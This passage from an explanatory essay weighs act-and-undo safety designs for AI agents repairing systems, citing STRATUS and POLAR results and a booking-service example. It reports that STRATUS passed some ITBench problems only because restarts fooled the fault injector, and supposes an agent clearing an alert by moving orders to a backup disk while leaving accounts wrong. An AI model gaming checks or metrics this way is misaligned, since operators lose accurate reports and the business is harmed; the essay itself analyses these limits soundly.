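| Several attempts without undoing the failed ones | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first cleaned up after the failed attempt. This is good evidence for starting each attempt from a known state, which a sandbox also allows. The complete version took about 14 minutes on average, well under the 45-minute wait in the earlier example.

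The results are weaker evidence for letting an agent repair production systems. Both benchmarks are small and use emulated systems. In eight of the ITBench problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failed components, because the program that injected the faults didn't recognize the restarted ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the evidence for this kind of rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

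The proof covers the severity only before and after each attempt, not during it, when the severity may be at 30 while real customers are using the service. The severity also includes only what somebody has chosen to monitor. If an agent clears an alert by moving five troublesome orders to a backup disk, the severity falls and the change is kept, although the company's accounts are now wrong.

Above all, STRATUS depends on actions it can undo. If it reran the reminder job, the duplicate texts would trigger no alert, so the severity wouldn't rise and the undo wouldn't start. Even if the undo did start, it couldn't recall the texts. Chen and colleagues list interactions with the outside world among the things their undo may not cover.

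Checking before each action avoids this problem but can lower agents' scores. *POLAR*, the system that blocks tool calls it can't find a way to reverse, raised agents' average scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. With the strongest model on retail tasks, the score fell from 0.383 to 0.173, perhaps partly because many useful actions can't be undone.

An act-and-undo design therefore suits programs whose actions stay inside the company's own machines. Once simpler actions have failed, the booking service could reasonably try this design on a group of web servers that store no data and have no texting key. The service should not use it on the reminder job.
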